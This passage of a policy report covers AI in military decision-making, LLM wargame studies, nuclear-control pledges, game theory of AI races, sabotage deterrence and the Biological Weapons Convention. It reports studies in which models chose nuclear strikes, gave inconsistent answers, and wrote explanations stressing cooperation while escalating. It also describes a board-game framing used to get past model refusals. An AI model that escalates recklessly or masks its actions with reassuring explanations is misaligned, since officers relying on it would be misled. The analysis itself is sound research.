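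A small rate per decision can add up over a long crisis, but not enough to explain the whole difference between the two studies. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 decisions across both players. If each decision had a 1.9% chance of nuclear use, about 45% of games would include it, compared with the 95% that Payne found. The remaining difference probably comes from the models and the design of the game, especially a scoring rule that rewarded the bolder player.

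### Experts, students and machines

Neither study included human players, so neither shows whether people would have done better. The best comparison with experts, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), uses older models. In it, 214 national security specialists in 48 teams advised an American president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. Halfway through, an AI-enabled American weapon misfired and killed Chinese crew members, and the teams had to plan what to do next.

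GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The results were more mixed than Payne's description of the study, which says it found the models significantly more aggressive than people. In the first half of the game, all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon choose targets.

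When Lamparth and colleagues had the models write out a team's discussion, the simulated advisers agreed with each other far too readily, so a president who consulted such a team would effectively get only one opinion. Describing all the advisers as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to the outcome.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with groups of graduate students in four simulations, on subjects such as Greenland and Taiwan. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random would have matched the students 17% to 33% of the time, about as often as the models did in the second round. The low agreement doesn't mean the models were wrong, since the students were not experts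 and the simulations had no correct answers.

Solopova and colleagues found that the models' explanations stressed stability and cooperation, even though every model chose significantly more severe actions in the second round. An officer who read only the explanations could miss the change.

### What a game without stakes can show

A model may treat a simulation, in which nobody dies, as fiction. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) presented a nuclear decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly. The opponent could not retaliate, and the instructions mentioned no civilians. Five of the nine models launched a strike in most runs under every condition. These rates are weak evidence of how the same models would respond to a general asking about a real country, since they might well refuse.

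A deployed system would also have other instructions, secret documents and officers who check its work. Payne suggests that models lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. That may be true, but the 214 experts in the war game were not in danger either, so comparing them with the models is fair at least in this respect.

A game is much better at showing that a model is unreliable, because an adviser that changes its answer when someone repeats the question is unreliable whether or not the crisis is real. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and the models gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of the escalation cases. In 24% of the cases, they recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. They also chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. The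 difference may partly reflect what the models have learned about each country's policy.

A model's decisions can also depend on the language in which it is used. In one of Touchent's scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. Testing an AI adviser only in English could therefore fail to show what it would recommend to officers who use it in another language. The study did not cover Chinese or Russian.

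Elbaum and Panter are more optimistic about this sensitivity, and think it is premature to restrict language models in national security work. They repeated part of Rivera's experiment with a small model, Mistral 7B, and added fewer than 50 words that told it to consider ways of calming the situation. The average escalation score fell by 57%, and the model stopped using nuclear weapons. Reducing the randomness of its answers also reduced escalation.

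The result shows that careful users can make a model more restrained with 50 words, at least in one game. Other words can presumably make it less restrained. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised DeepSeek's rate of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points. An officer in a real crisis would be quite likely to write something similar.

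The games are a reason to be cautious about following a model's advice, but they cannot show how likely AI is to cause a war, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

### What governments have promised

At their November 2024 meeting in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need to keep "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was the first such statement by the two countries. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the White House published this wording and that China's official summary of the meeting echoed it. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have now said something similar.

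The United Nations General Assembly has passed resolutions on autonomous weapons since 2023, at first with only a few votes against. Russia opposed them from the start, and the United States joined it in 2025. Both countries also voted against the Assembly's first resolution on AI in the command of nuclear weapons, which passed that year. Such resolutions are not binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that 163 states supported an October 2026 resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons.

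Those negotiations would take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal.

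The members met in Geneva in November 2026 and agreed on a compromise that gives a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" because a treaty remains possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, since governments had already discussed the subject for more than ten years.

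Even a strong treaty of this kind would deal mainly with weapons that select and attack targets themselves. It would not cover an AI system that only advises a commander, and the nuclear pledges cover such a system only at the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

Two days before the Geneva talks ended, Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. On 20 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told the television channel CNBC what the two had agreed about military AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence" or "SI". He described it in three ways:

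- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The first of these promises covers every military decision, including whether a ship's gun fires at an incoming missile. The other two cover only major actions, and the last concerns only how an operation begins.

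In 2024, readers could compare the US and Chinese governments' summaries. For the new understanding, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* both rely on Bessent's interview and quote no Chinese official on its terms. His remarks are good evidence that Trump and Xi discussed military AI, but weak evidence of what China promised. A Chinese text could show which terms Xi accepted.

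The understanding is broader than the 2024 pledge because it goes beyond nuclear weapons. The pledge is more precise, though, since it is fairly clear what counts as using a nuclear weapon.

### How much a human has to do

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has explained what makes a military action major, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. An invasion surely qualifies, but it is less clear whether a cyberattack on a power grid or a drone sinking a single patrol boat would. An exchange of fire between two drones in a strait would probably not count as major until it had escalated into a battle.

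The word "involved" is just as vague. It covers an officer who approves each target, one who watches a screen and can press a stop button, and one who switched the system on the day before. If a system proposes 200 targets an hour to one officer, that leaves 18 seconds for each. The Patriot crew in 2003 had more time than that and still accepted the computer's mistake.

The nuclear pledge has a similar gap because it reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for people but allows AI to produce the warning they act on. A president who ordered a strike because of a machine's false alarm would still have full control in the pledge's sense. If Petrov had passed on the false satellite warning in 1983 without comment, people would still have decided whether to launch.

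Checking whether a country keeps such a promise is also difficult. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a software update can allow a drone that once waited for a person's approval to attack without it. Battlefield evidence may not help either, since public information does not always reveal how far people were involved in an attack, according to A News. Detailed records could show who approved what, but an army would be unlikely to give them to a rival because they would also reveal how its weapons choose targets.

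Leaders' self-interest can partly replace inspection as a reason to believe their promise to decide for themselves whether to start a nuclear war. They already want to make that decision, so they give up little by promising to do so, but they would probably have behaved the same way without the promise. Domestic law could provide further assurance. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Mark Kelly, a Democratic US senator, introduced two bills in June to preserve human accountability and judgement in the American armed forces, and that neither has passed.

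### The case for speed

Armed forces have good reasons to automate some decisions. A missile that flies just above the waves may appear 25 km from a ship. At 300 metres a second it arrives in 83 seconds, or in 28 seconds at three times that speed. If twenty arrive together, no officer can approve each shot, so many warships already have guns that can find and fire at incoming missiles by themselves. An enemy can also jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can finish its attack alone is much harder to stop.

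A country that gave up these systems while its rival kept them would lose ships and soldiers. Bessent saw no conflict between the understanding with Xi and the American effort to stay ahead in AI. Frudd reports that Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, had announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

The argument for automation is much weaker for nuclear weapons. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine perhaps 10 or 15 minutes. But a country whose own submarines would survive the attack can retaliate the next day, so it loses little by waiting to find out whether the warning is real. A country that fears losing its leaders and its missiles in the first strike has more reason to automate. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to make sure it could retaliate even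 if its leaders were dead. By most accounts it still left the final step to officers in a bunker.

Governments could keep most of the benefit of speed at sea and in the air by automating defence but not retaliation. A ship's gun could fire automatically at incoming missiles, while only a person could order an attack on the ship or base that launched them. If the gun fired by mistake, it would waste ammunition or, at worst, bring down an aircraft. That could still cause a crisis, but people would have time to investigate before anyone fired back.

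## When shared exposure gives rivals a reason to cooperate

In *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (GCSP, 2026), the centre's director, Thomas Greminger, argues that no responsible country wants to unleash a catastrophe and that this instinct for self-preservation may make cooperation possible. He may be right, but two states that both fear a catastrophe can still each choose policies that make it more likely.

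### Care or haste

Suppose two rival states are each developing a powerful AI model. A careful state tests its model thoroughly before using it, and a hasty one skips most of the tests. A catastrophe would do 100 units of harm to each state, by that state's own measure. Each hasty state raises the probability of a catastrophe by 5 percentage points, which adds 5 units of expected harm to each state. The hasty state also gains something for itself, such as earlier profits or a military advantage.

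If acting hastily gains a state 3, it still loses 2 overall, whatever the other state does, so both states choose care without a treaty. Game theorists call this a harmony game.

If haste gains a state 7, choosing it leaves that state 2 better off whatever its rival does, because the rival bears half of the harm. Both states therefore choose haste, and each ends up 3 worse off than if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The states fear the catastrophe as much as they did in the harmony game, but they choose haste anyway.

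Now suppose a state gains 3 by being hasty, but a single hasty state brings the full 5% risk and a second adds nothing. This could happen if both states' models had the same dangerous ability and one leak would give it to terrorists everywhere. If its rival is careful, a state loses 2 by being hasty. If its rival is hasty, a state that is careful gives up the gain of 3 without reducing the risk. Each state therefore wants to do what the other does, which makes this an assurance game.

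| | Harmony game | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |
| One hasty | Hasty −2, careful −5 | Hasty +2, careful −5 | Hasty −2, careful −5 |
| Both hasty | −7 each | −3 each | −2 each |

The choice also depends on what leaders believe. A president who thinks his country would lose 40 rather than 100 in the catastrophe expects to lose only 2 from his own haste, so a gain of 3 is enough to tempt him. Good evidence that a danger is severe can therefore provide some of the restraint that a treaty would.

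### Enforcement and reassurance

An agreement adds nothing in the harmony game, but in the prisoner's dilemma it must include enforcement, because each state would gain by breaking an unenforced promise. If inspectors always caught haste, a penalty of more than 2 would be enough to deter it. If they caught it one time in four, the penalty would have to exceed 8.

No world government can impose such penalties. The economist Scott Barrett (1999) wrote that in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma "decentralization is fatal to the collective good". States that face the same choice repeatedly can do better, because a state that cheats gains 2 once but loses 3 in every later round if its rival retaliates quickly. The threat of retaliation fails if the cheating stays hidden, or if the cheater expects to win so completely that later rounds won't matter.

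States can also write penalties into a treaty. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries outside it, so joining became more attractive as more countries joined.

In an assurance game, states need reassurance rather than penalties, because neither wants to be the only hasty one. Let *q* be the probability that the rival is careful. A careful state then loses 5 × (1 − *q*) on average, and a hasty one loses 2, so care is better if *q* is above 60%. Universal care is harder to achieve with more states. If there are ten other states and each is 95% likely to be careful, the chance that all ten are careful is just under 60%, so even a state that would prefer universal care would choose haste.

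Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, try to work out which game the leading powers are playing. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI at least as capable as the best people in every kind of mental work. They start with payoffs that supporters of a race might accept: 3 each if neither state races, 2 each if both do, and 4 for a lone racer whose rival gets 0. That is a prisoner's dilemma. They then make three changes:

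- They lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because a race increases the risk of catastrophe.
- They lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, because winning might not bring domination.
- They raise the payoff when neither races from 3 to 5, because cooperation would make AI safer.

The result is an assurance game. The numbers are only meant to rank the outcomes, but the conclusion depends on the last change. Without it, racing would do better than restraint against a rival that races and no worse against one that shows restraint. That change credits restraint with the benefits of successful cooperation, but the argument still needs to show, among other things, that rivals can cooperate.

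### Weakest links and best shots

Safety from a pandemic is a public good, meaning people benefit from it whether or not they helped provide it. This tempts each country to leave the effort to others, which economists call free riding.

The strength of the temptation depends on how the countries' efforts combine. Economists had usually assumed that they add up, but *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other possibilities. In a weakest-link problem, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contribution provides. A sea wall around an island, for example, is only as good as its lowest stretch. In a best-shot problem, only the largest contribution counts, as when one laboratory designs a vaccine that everyone can use.

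Free riding makes little sense in a weakest-link problem, because a country that neglects its own safeguards endangers itself too. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this with volunteers. As they expected, free riding was lowest in weakest-link games and highest in best-shot games. But their players moved in turn, so the second could see what the first had done. Rival states often cannot see how carefully the other side tests its AI models.

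Barrett, in *Why cooperate?*, expands the list to five types. AI offers an example of each:

| Type | What safety depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The largest contribution | Finding and fixing a flaw in software that everyone uses |
| Weakest link | The smallest contribution | Keeping the weights of a dangerous model unpublished |
| Aggregate effort | The sum of all contributions | Reducing the number of poorly protected computers that attackers can take over |
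| Mutual restraint | What states agree not to do | Leaving each other's hospitals and power grids alone |
| Coordination | Everyone using the same standard | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident |

One danger can involve several types of problem. A single country could develop a vaccine against an engineered virus, but screening orders for dangerous DNA is a weakest-link problem if attackers can buy from any country that doesn't screen.

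### How Cold War rivals eradicated smallpox

As long as smallpox circulated in one country, travellers could carry it to any other, so every country had to keep vaccinating. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide eradication campaign in 1958 and donated well over a billion doses of vaccine. An American doctor, Donald Henderson, led the intensified campaign that the World Health Organization began in 1967, and the United States was its largest international donor. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

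*The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007) reports that eradicating smallpox brought the world benefits more than 400 times the costs. The campaign still had trouble raising money and could have failed, although theory suggested that free riding should not be a problem. Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance* reports that international donors gave $98 million, while the countries where smallpox was endemic, most of them poor, spent $200 million, about two-thirds of the total. The United States now recovers its contribution every 26 days through savings on vaccination and health care.

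Some of the weakest links were countries that wanted to eliminate the disease but lacked the means. They needed vaccine, money and trained staff, and neither penalties nor reassurance would have helped them. A poor country today whose hospitals cannot afford to replace vulnerable computers also needs resources.

Smallpox was an easier problem than AI in several ways. Nobody made money from letting it circulate, a rash is much easier to spot than a secret training run, and the work could end once the disease was eradicated. Even so, cooperation against the disease did not extend to the use of smallpox as a weapon. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, said the Soviet Union had stockpiled the virus for use in war.

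### What the United States and China could share

An unsafe self-driving car in Shenzhen is a problem for China, but a model that makes biological weapons easier to design endangers everyone. In *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, Daniel Castro (2025) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, uses this contrast to argue that China and the United States should cooperate on a short list of dangers. He does not expect them to adopt common laws, but he wants their researchers to share records of AI failures and jointly test whether people can misuse advanced models. Both countries already pay for such work separately, and a serious accident in either could lead other governments to restrict both countries' products.

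The Brookings–Tsinghua proposals start with similarly limited steps. Chan proposes that the two governments share information about people who have tried to misuse AI, including their requests, patterns of behaviour and likely aims. An attacker who tries an American model one week and a Chinese one the next might look harmless to each company on its own. Qi Haotian recommends small, separate projects, because each one that succeeds makes the next less risky. This is a sensible way to build confidence in an assurance game, but it is less useful in a prisoner's dilemma, because a state could behave well in small matters and cheat in a large one.

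Zheng Lefeng doubts that the two countries can manage the danger alone, since attackers could turn to a third country with looser rules. He sees an agreement between them as the start of a wider one. That seems right for rules about releasing models, where one exception can undo everyone else's work. A hotline between two countries depends less on others joining, because it is useful whenever the crisis is between those two.

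### The risks of joint safety research

Castro writes that none of this work requires trust, only technical competence. That is too optimistic, as Bucknall and colleagues show by identifying four ways in which joint safety research could go wrong:

- It could make AI more capable everywhere. Training models on people's ratings of their answers, for example, made them better behaved but also more useful.
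- It could help the rival catch up, since the side that is behind has more to learn.
- It could reveal secrets. Researchers who study whether AI could attack a country's power grid may need to know where the grid is weak.
- It could give a dishonest partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software.

They judge verification and protocols to be the least risky areas. Verification means developing ways to check claims, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Protocols are written procedures and standards, which mostly record what both sides already know. Shared computing infrastructure and joint tests of models are harder. A good test for a dangerous ability can require techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and a rival could use those techniques to improve its own model.

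Of the two safer areas, verification looks more valuable, because it could provide the confidence that an assurance game requires. But an inspector who counts the chips in a data centre may also learn how its security works, and a partner could build a hidden way to fake compliance into the verification tools. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders who find flaws.

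Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so sharing the design made the United States safer too. It could also explain the early locks without revealing how its weapons worked. AI safety methods may be harder to share without revealing how the models they protect work.

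### Keeping a technological lead

Many American politicians and AI executives would rather stay ahead of China than depend on its cooperation. In July 2026 Donald Trump said of the AI race, "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period".

The strongest reason to seek a lead is fear of what a rival might do with one. If AGI let its owner overpower every other country, an authoritarian government that got it first could make its rule permanent, and no treaty would protect the losers. A lead could also improve safety, because a country that is a year ahead can spend six months testing a dangerous model and still be in front. Safety researchers also need access to the most capable models to find out what goes wrong with them.

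Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a small lead might not bring domination and a large one would be hard to keep. Rivals can steal a model's weights, and AI companies are far from able to stop the best-funded government spies. Racing also leaves less time for safety work. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it.

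A country that races may also persuade its rival to race. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no real race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing little, researchers still moved between countries and many leading models were open-weight. That evidence has since weakened. In 2026 the US government temporarily blocked foreigners from using two Anthropic models, the Chinese government proposed export limits, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its best model.

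The argument that a lead in AI improves safety holds only if the lead is long and the leader uses it for testing. The best open models, most of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by only a few months. A lead also gives little protection against some shared dangers. The country with the best AI would still be vulnerable to a contagious virus released abroad, although it might develop a vaccine sooner.

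### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear age's mutual assured destruction. They expect that if a state tried to dominate the world with superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals might begin by spying and secretly corrupting the model's training, then launch a cyberattack on the data centre's power supply, and bomb the data centre as a last resort.

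MAIM is attractive because it needs neither trust nor a treaty, since the states enforce restraint themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a hasty state comes out 2 ahead if nobody interferes. Suppose sabotage would stop the project before it brought any gain or danger, wasting an investment worth 6. Haste then leaves the state worse off on average once the chance of sabotage exceeds 25%.

For this to work, each side must be able to see what the other is building and disrupt it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that states could improve both abilities to make the standoff more stable. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that developers have strong reasons to improve their security. If cyberattacks stop working, only missiles are left, and a government that wrongly suspects a secret project might fire them. Better chips and methods will also shrink the data centre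 needed for a given model, so sabotage can delay dangerous AI but probably not prevent it.

An accident could also be mistaken for sabotage. If test agents like those that entered Hugging Face got into a Chinese AI laboratory while both governments were threatening sabotage, Chinese officials would have good reason to think the sabotage had begun.

Hendrycks and colleagues recognise some of these problems. They recommend agreed steps of escalation, inspections that reveal no secrets, and data centres far from cities. These precautions are sensible, but several require the two sides to cooperate, so deterrence is less of an alternative to agreement than it first appears. Deterrence also does nothing to stop a terrorist who has downloaded a model, so they combine it with controls on AI chips and model weights.

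### Preparing for the blow

A country can also try to make itself harder to hurt. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for resilience in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They doubt that governments can keep AI from people who would misuse it for long, and they worry that concentrating it in a few companies would make society more fragile. They would put more effort into defences that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as better network security and stronger public health systems.

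Many resilience measures are worth taking whatever rivals decide. A hospital that keeps good backups is safer from criminals, foreign spies and failures at its software suppliers. Alternative suppliers help too, as they did after NotPetya. Resilience also protects against natural disease.

Hendrycks and colleagues object that attackers have the advantage in biology and cyber operations, the two fields that matter most. A virus can spread for months while scientists work on a vaccine, and power and water companies may leave known computer flaws unrepaired for years. The objection is stronger for contagious diseases than for computers, because companies can repair these flaws faster if someone pays for it. Even in biology, good preparation can reduce deaths.

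Resilience can also weaken states' reason to be careful. Suppose better defences reduce a catastrophe's harm from 100 to 40, so that each hasty state causes each side an average loss of 2 instead of 5. If a state gains 3 from haste, the harmony game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states choose haste and each loses 1. Without the defences, both would have been careful and lost nothing. Resilience is therefore most valuable when states would be hasty even without it. If each state gains 7 from haste, for example, the defences turn a loss of 3 each into a gain of 3.

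Shared exposure can also divide countries with unequal protection. A rich state that has prepared well has less reason to be careful, but its haste still exposes a poor neighbour to the full harm.

### Terrorists and the tools governments want

Governments have little to gain from terrorists getting help with a biological weapon. Preventing it costs some money and annoys some legitimate researchers, so rushing ahead without safeguards would gain governments little and could lead to enormous losses. Zheng adds that the two powers could limit what non-state actors can do without limiting each other's AI development. Such an agreement would not require either side to give up an advantage over the other.

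Cyber operations are different because governments use the same tools as criminals. Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary halt to dangerous AI development would fail because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it. In Hass and Chan's interview *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, published before the May 2026 summit in Beijing, Chan similarly expected neither country to accept binding limits on its own military AI.

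A spy agency that discovers a flaw in a common operating system can report it, which protects both its own country's hospitals and a rival's ministries, or keep it secret and use it for spying. The US National Security Agency kept secret the Windows flaw that NotPetya later exploited. Governments that keep such weapons for themselves can therefore add to the danger from other attackers.

Sharing information about attackers runs into the same conflict. Anthropic believed that the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign worked for the Chinese state. If the company told Beijing how it had caught the group, the group might learn how to avoid detection next time. Some criminals also work for governments part of the time, or enjoy their protection. Rivals would do better to start by sharing information about suspected biological terrorists or gangs that extort money from hospitals than about spies.

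An agreement about non-state actors could still restrain states indirectly. Zheng observes that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, though mainly about governments, also made nuclear terrorism harder because governments had to control their laboratories, companies and exports. AI is cheaper and far more widespread than enriched uranium, so similar controls would be less effective.

### The price for poorer countries

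Controls that keep dangerous AI from terrorists can also limit poorer countries' access to useful AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to license the sale of advanced chips and track where they are. They also suggest chips that need regular authorisation and stop working if someone moves them to a forbidden place. A university in Ghana could then lose its computers because of a decision in Washington. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed that it is reasonable to fear this.

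Qi fears that broad limits would widen the gap between rich and poor countries. He adds that many developing countries are also more exposed to cybercrime and attacks on infrastructure, and less able to deal with them, so he wants cooperation to include technical help and training. China has its own reasons for making this argument, since it sells AI abroad and wants influence over the rules, but the objection to broad limits could still be valid.

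A government asked to accept controls will reasonably want to know what it gets in return. The Montreal Protocol set up a fund to help poorer countries replace the chemicals it banned, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised its members access to peaceful nuclear technology. An AI agreement could offer cheap access to safe models, and money and engineers to repair vulnerable systems. This would also help the countries paying for it, because a government that benefits from an agreement has more reason to enforce it at home.

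## The Biological Weapons Convention, a ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons. It has no inspectors and no fixed penalties. Its members agreed that biological weapons were a danger to everyone, but the Soviet Union, one of the most powerful members, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

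### What the members promised

In 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons because they have "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" (quoted in Patrick and Barton, 2024, *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology*). Three years later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened the Biological Weapons Convention for signature.

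Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, or weapons to deliver them. They must destroy any stocks they have and prevent anyone on their territory from making such weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of biological weapons in war.

The ban depends on purpose, so a laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine but not to make a weapon. This wording covers a pathogen designed by AI as fully as one known in 1972. But an inspector cannot tell from a vial what its owner intends to do with it.

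The treaty has 189 members. *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) lists Israel, Egypt and Syria among the few states outside it. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France each have a veto. The Soviet Union could therefore have blocked any investigation of itself. Members are also supposed to report every year on their laboratories and unusual outbreaks, but many don't, and nobody checks the reports.

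The rules on chemical weapons are much stronger. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has its own inspectors. It also has an elected executive council and a yearly meeting of all members, as TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* describes.

| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty in force since | 1975 | 1997 |
| Members | 189 | 193 |
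| Permanent staff | A handful | About 500 |
| Routine inspections | None | Yes, including at private factories |
| Stocks destroyed under inspection | None | About 72,000 tonnes, finished in 2023 |

Inspections have not ended cheating on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017. The investigators could at least collect evidence and say who was responsible, which no international body has a standing right to do for biological weapons.

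### A programme disguised as medicine

After signing the treaty, Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat, which officially made vaccines and medicines but did much of its work on weapons. It employed tens of thousands of scientists, worked on plague and, by Ken Alibek's account, helped to stockpile smallpox.

Soviet leaders had good reason to know that such weapons could harm their own people. Patrick and Barton report that smallpox escaped from a Soviet weapons facility near Aralsk in 1971, killing three people, and that the government concealed the escape. The programme expanded anyway and continued after the anthrax accident at Sverdlovsk.

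Western governments suspected a violation after Sverdlovsk but had no right to inspect the site. The best evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in 1989. Under a 1992 arrangement, American, British and Russian experts began visiting each other's sites, but the visits stopped within a few years and Russia never opened its military laboratories. According to Patrick and Barton, the US government believes that Russia and North Korea still have secret programmes. Both countries deny it.

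Alibek later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too. In December 1991 he visited American sites with a Soviet delegation and found no weapons programme. If his superiors had also believed the Americans were cheating, inspections might have reassured them, as in an assurance game. If they wanted an advantage, only the fear of exposure or punishment might have stopped them. Historians cannot easily tell these motives apart, since suspicion of the Americans was also a convenient excuse. Whatever the motive, the treaty and the shared danger of biological weapons did not stop the Soviet programme.

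### The failure of 2001

In 1995 the members began negotiating an addition to the treaty. Under it, governments would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories and accepted visits to them. A new organisation would have investigated suspected violations.

In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. It argued that inspectors would miss determined cheats, and that their visits would expose drug companies' trade secrets and could reveal weaknesses in American defences against biological attack. That December it tried to end the negotiations formally, and the treaty's review conference broke up without an agreement. Other members could have gone ahead without the United States but didn't. Some had their own objections, or wanted the new agreement to loosen Western export controls.

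Iraq's case suggests that the first American argument was partly right. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors there had far greater powers than the draft would have allowed, yet Iraq denied having made biological weapons until 1995. The inspectors made progress by comparing records, which showed that Iraq had imported many tonnes more of nutrients for growing bacteria than its hospitals could have used. So inspectors can expose a large programme, but it took them four years in a defeated country with little power to refuse them.

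The argument about trade secrets was weaker, because chemical companies have secrets too, and they accepted inspections under rules that let a factory conceal equipment or documents unrelated to weapons. Governments still give trade secrets as a reason for having no inspection body, according to Prior.

### Vaccines, beer and weapons

A ban on biological weapons is harder to verify than bans on most other weapons because the equipment for making them has many innocent uses. A steel tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine could also grow them for a weapon. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, recalls that officials once considered restrictions on breweries for the same reason.

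Measuring stocks of microbes doesn't help much either. A nuclear inspector can weigh a country's uranium and ask where the missing kilograms went, but microbes multiply, so the amount in a freezer is weak evidence of how much a laboratory could produce.

Evidence gathered from a distance can mislead. In 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with cruise missiles, partly because of a soil sample taken nearby. American officials suspected the factory of making an ingredient of nerve gas, which is a chemical weapon, though Lewis cites the strike as a mistake about biological weapons. The example still supports his point that remote verification is difficult without the other side's consent.

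AI could help inspectors do what they did in Iraq on a larger scale, by comparing a country's purchases, publications and satellite images with its declarations. Suppose 10,000 laboratories worldwide could do weapons work and ten of them secretly do. An AI system that flags 90% of the guilty laboratories and 1% of the innocent ones would flag nine guilty laboratories and about 100 innocent ones, so only about one in twelve flagged laboratories would be guilty. The list would be a poor basis for sanctions, let alone military strikes, but it would be very useful for choosing which laboratories to visit if there were inspectors to visit them.

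AI could also make a secret programme harder to find. Biopreparat needed so many people that one of them was likely to talk eventually. If AI and automated laboratories allowed 50 people to do the work of 5,000, a programme would have fewer possible defectors and fewer buildings for satellites to photograph. Nobody has shown that a programme could shrink that much, but a shift towards smaller programmes would be worrying because the treaty has depended on defectors to expose violations.

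AI may also make an attack either harder or easier to trace. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* includes a warning from the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense that AI could design agents that current methods cannot trace to their makers. The commission also thinks AI can improve those methods. The company Radical Numerics claims its model can already recognise both natural and AI-engineered pathogens.

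### Trump's AI verification system

On 23 September 2025 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the treaty by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Washington Times (2025) reports that he also promised a meeting with world leaders and blamed the COVID-19 pandemic on "reckless experiments overseas".

This was surprising because the United States had opposed verification for more than two decades. But Trump spent less than two minutes on it, and neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026). No design for the system appears to have become public since.

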